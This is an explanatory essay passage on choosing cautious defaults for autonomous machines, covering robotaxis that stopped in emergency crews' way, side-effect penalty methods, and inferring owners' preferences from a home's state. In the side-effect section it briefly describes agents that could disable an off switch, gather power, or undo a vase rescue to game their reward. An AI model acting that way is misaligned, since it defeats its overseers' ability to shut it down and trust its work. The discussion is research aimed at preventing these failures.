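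TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six occasions on which emergency crews had to take control of a Waymo car and move it. One was near a fire in Redwood City, where the highway patrol had turned all the traffic around but the car couldn't turn. In Austin in October 2025, a Waymo car reversed over a fire hose and was stuck there once the hose filled with pressurised water. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Its examples include cars that drove into emergency scenes as well as cars that blocked the way, so only some of them are evidence that stopping can be unsafe.

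How much harm the stops did is harder to establish. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes city memos recording at least 68 cases of self-driving cars interfering with emergency crews in San Francisco. It also looks at a pedestrian's death that some people had linked to Cruise cars delaying an ambulance. Cruise denied blocking the ambulance, and two emergency physicians thought a one-minute delay was unlikely to have mattered for someone so badly hurt. Nobody has published how often robotaxis stopped without causing trouble, or avoided a crash by stopping.

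These cases differ from the desk in who bears the harm. The owner can agree in advance that the robot should leave unfamiliar papers alone, and any inconvenience is mostly hers, but a patient waiting for an ambulance has made no such agreement. Even a sensible default can harm people who didn't agree to it. When a passenger falls asleep and doesn't respond, Waymo's assistants often have to call 911. Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that there were 99 such calls in Austin in nine months and that about 3% of them end with a trip to hospital. The default is valuable for those passengers, but every call ties up a crew that somebody else may need.

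### Measuring change against doing nothing

Researchers who study side effects have tried to define a cautious default for a machine that has no information about the relevant preferences. They compare the result of an action with an *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the machine did nothing, and penalise the difference.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure the difference by what an action puts out of reach. Let R(s → x) be 1 if the world is already in state x, γ to the power of the number of steps if the machine can get there from s, and 0 if it can't. (When outcomes are random, R is an average.) The penalty for being in state s when the baseline is b is

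penalty = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b → x) − R(s → x), 0)

where the sum runs over all N possible states x.

Suppose the owner's handwritten sheets can be in three places, and γ is 0.9. From the bin, the robot can put them back on the desk in one step, or the lorry can take them in one step:

| Where the sheets are | Reach desk | Reach bin | Reach lorry | Penalty if the baseline is the desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
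| Desk | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Bin | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

The penalty for losing the sheets is 19 times the penalty for moving them to the bin. The calculation used no information about what the owner wants, but it needed a description of the world that distinguishes these sheets from other paper. Otherwise, tomorrow's flyers would seem to restore the lost sheets.

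*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces states with goals. The designer gives the machine a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty for action a is

penalty = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

where Qᵢ is how well the machine could still achieve goal i afterwards. The machine subtracts a scaled version of this from its reward. In small grid worlds, even randomly generated goals made it more careful. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, to discourage the machine from collecting power. In one test the machine left its own off switch working, because disabling it would have raised what it could achieve.

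Both methods depend on when "doing nothing" begins. If the baseline is a world in which the machine never acted, the machine may undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a machine rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the machine, so after collecting its reward, the machine has a reason to put the vase back on the belt. To prevent this, both methods compare each action with doing nothing from that step on.

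This *stepwise* baseline fails when the machine is in the middle of something. If the notes are in the recycling bin and the lorry is about to arrive, doing nothing means losing them, so the loss is the baseline and has no penalty. Taking the notes out has a penalty of 0.06 under relative reachability, because it puts the "lorry" state further away. Under attainable utility preservation, suppose one auxiliary goal is to read the sheets in order, worth 10 if they are on the desk and 0 if they are gone. Rescuing them then has a penalty of 10, the same as destroying them when doing nothing would have left them safe. A simpler case is a car halfway round a bend, where doing nothing means driving off the road.

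Krakovna and colleagues can reduce the problem by having the robot predict further ahead. If the robot's model includes the lorry, it can count the later loss when it first considers putting the notes in the bin. This doesn't help if the notes are already in the bin, perhaps because the owner dropped them there by mistake. For such cases, designers have to specify what "doing nothing" means at each stage of a task. For a half-finished job, it should often mean putting things back.

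### What the state of a home records

An inaction baseline treats every feature of a home as equally worth preserving. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that a robot can do better, because people have already arranged their homes to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a room that people cross every day, they have probably been walking around it, which suggests that they want it intact.

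Their algorithm works backwards from the state the robot finds on arrival. For each set of preferences θ the person might have, it calculates

P(present state | θ) = the total probability of every past that ends in this state, if someone with preferences θ had been acting

and favours the preferences that make the present state likely. The method can also permit irreversible changes. In one test world, a toy train is running and somebody has evidently used up batteries to keep it going, so the robot infers that using batteries is acceptable. A penalty on irreversible change would discourage it.

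Looking at the desk gives the desk robot fresh evidence without interrupting the owner, which its other methods can't do. Her answers are eight months old, but the desk shows what she has done lately. As an invented example, suppose she would throw out an unwanted pile on one working day in five. If the handwritten pile has been there for ten working days, the robot's estimate that she wants it cleared falls from 85% to 38%.

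The real pile appeared today, so the robot can't yet infer anything from its survival. It can infer more from how the pile was made, because somebody spent hours writing forty pages and then attached sticky notes. If such a pile is 20 times as likely when she wants to keep it as when she doesn't, the estimated probability that she doesn't want to keep it falls to 22%. With the losses assumed earlier (60 minutes for wrongly recycling a sheet and 1 minute for wrongly leaving one), the robot should leave the pile where it is without asking.

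To make this inference, the robot has to know how handwriting gets onto paper. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot already knows how the world works and which features could matter. If handwriting were not among those features, the robot would stay at 85%.

The argument is also weak for things nobody had a reason to touch. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a vase stands out of everyone's way. It would be intact whether or not anyone valued it, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact. The same is largely true of a box that has sat in the attic for ten years. The desk robot has also been clearing flyers for eight months, so a desk without flyers reflects the robot's behaviour as much as the owner's wishes. To infer those wishes from the state of the home, the robot would have to leave out everything it had changed itself.

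### Choosing the default for the case

The crash and the obstructions seem to require opposite defaults, since one car should have stayed still and the others should have moved. The cases differ in whether the machine can undo the action, whether the task is already under way, and whether the harm comes from acting or from delay.

| Case | Under way? | What doing nothing leads to | What acting leads to | Better default |
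|---|---|---|---|---|
| New handwritten pile on the desk | No | Slight untidiness, unless there is a deadline | Possibly permanent loss | Leave it |
| Notes in the bin, lorry due | Yes | Permanent loss | A minute's work, easily reversed | Take them out |
| Car has just hit something | Yes | A blocked lane | Possibly fatal injury | Stay still until a person has looked |
| Car is in an ambulance's way | Yes | Growing delay | A small detour | Move aside if the way is clear |

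To pick the right row, the machine needs a much simpler model of its surroundings than it needs for ordinary driving. A contact sensor can detect a collision, and a microphone can pick up a siren. The hard cases fall into two rows at once, such as a car that has hit somebody and is also blocking the ambulance on its way to them. Staying put is the better choice, because the crew can walk the last few metres, but moving could kill the person underneath. At the Cruise crash, the emergency crew asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

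### Can engineers test a default in advance?

Supporters of fixed fallbacks accept that any default will sometimes be wrong, but argue that it is at least predictable. Engineers can test "stay still after any contact" on thousands of recorded and simulated collisions before a car goes on the road, and fire crews can train for it. A preference model's guess depends on its data and can change with every retraining, so earlier tests may no longer apply.

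This is a good argument for fixing the action in advance, but it doesn't cover the trigger. Cruise's pullover was a planned fallback, selected because of a wrong classification. A test that supplied the correct classification would have passed. Engineers also test only the cases they think of. Koopman quotes staff at Cruise who called the situation an "insane hypothetical", and he advises companies not to let developers' sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety analysis. Still, once Cruise knew about the error, it could correct one behaviour in all 950 cars.

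Engineers can easily test whether the robot at the desk can leave an item alone, but the rule "leave anything unfamiliar" is triggered only if the robot notices that the item is unfamiliar. If the rule is instead that no paper leaves the house without approval, engineers can also test the trigger.

### Evidence that would settle the question

For cars, companies would need to report every unplanned stop, including how long it lasted, whether anyone needed the space, and how it ended. Current incentives cover only extreme cases. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that the state's new rule applies to blockages of more than 30 minutes, over ten times as long as the blockage on Nueces Street. Investigators could then replay the reported incidents in simulation under three fallbacks: staying put, pulling over, and waiting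 ten seconds for a person before moving. Outsiders should add other scenarios, including people under the car and ambulances behind it. If staying put did the least harm after collisions but the most near emergency scenes, companies should choose the fallback by situation. If the cars often misjudged the situation, it would be better to use the fallback that did the least harm when used in the wrong situation.

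In homes, researchers could have robots leave every unfamiliar object alone until evening, then ask the owners whether the delay had caused any trouble, and how much. If 300 such delays caused no trouble, the true rate of troublesome delays would be below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Researchers could also ask owners which objects they want left alone, and check whether the method of Shah and colleagues predicts the answers better than assuming they want nothing touched. They should count objects that arrived the same day separately, because the state of the home has had the least time to reflect what the owners want done with them.
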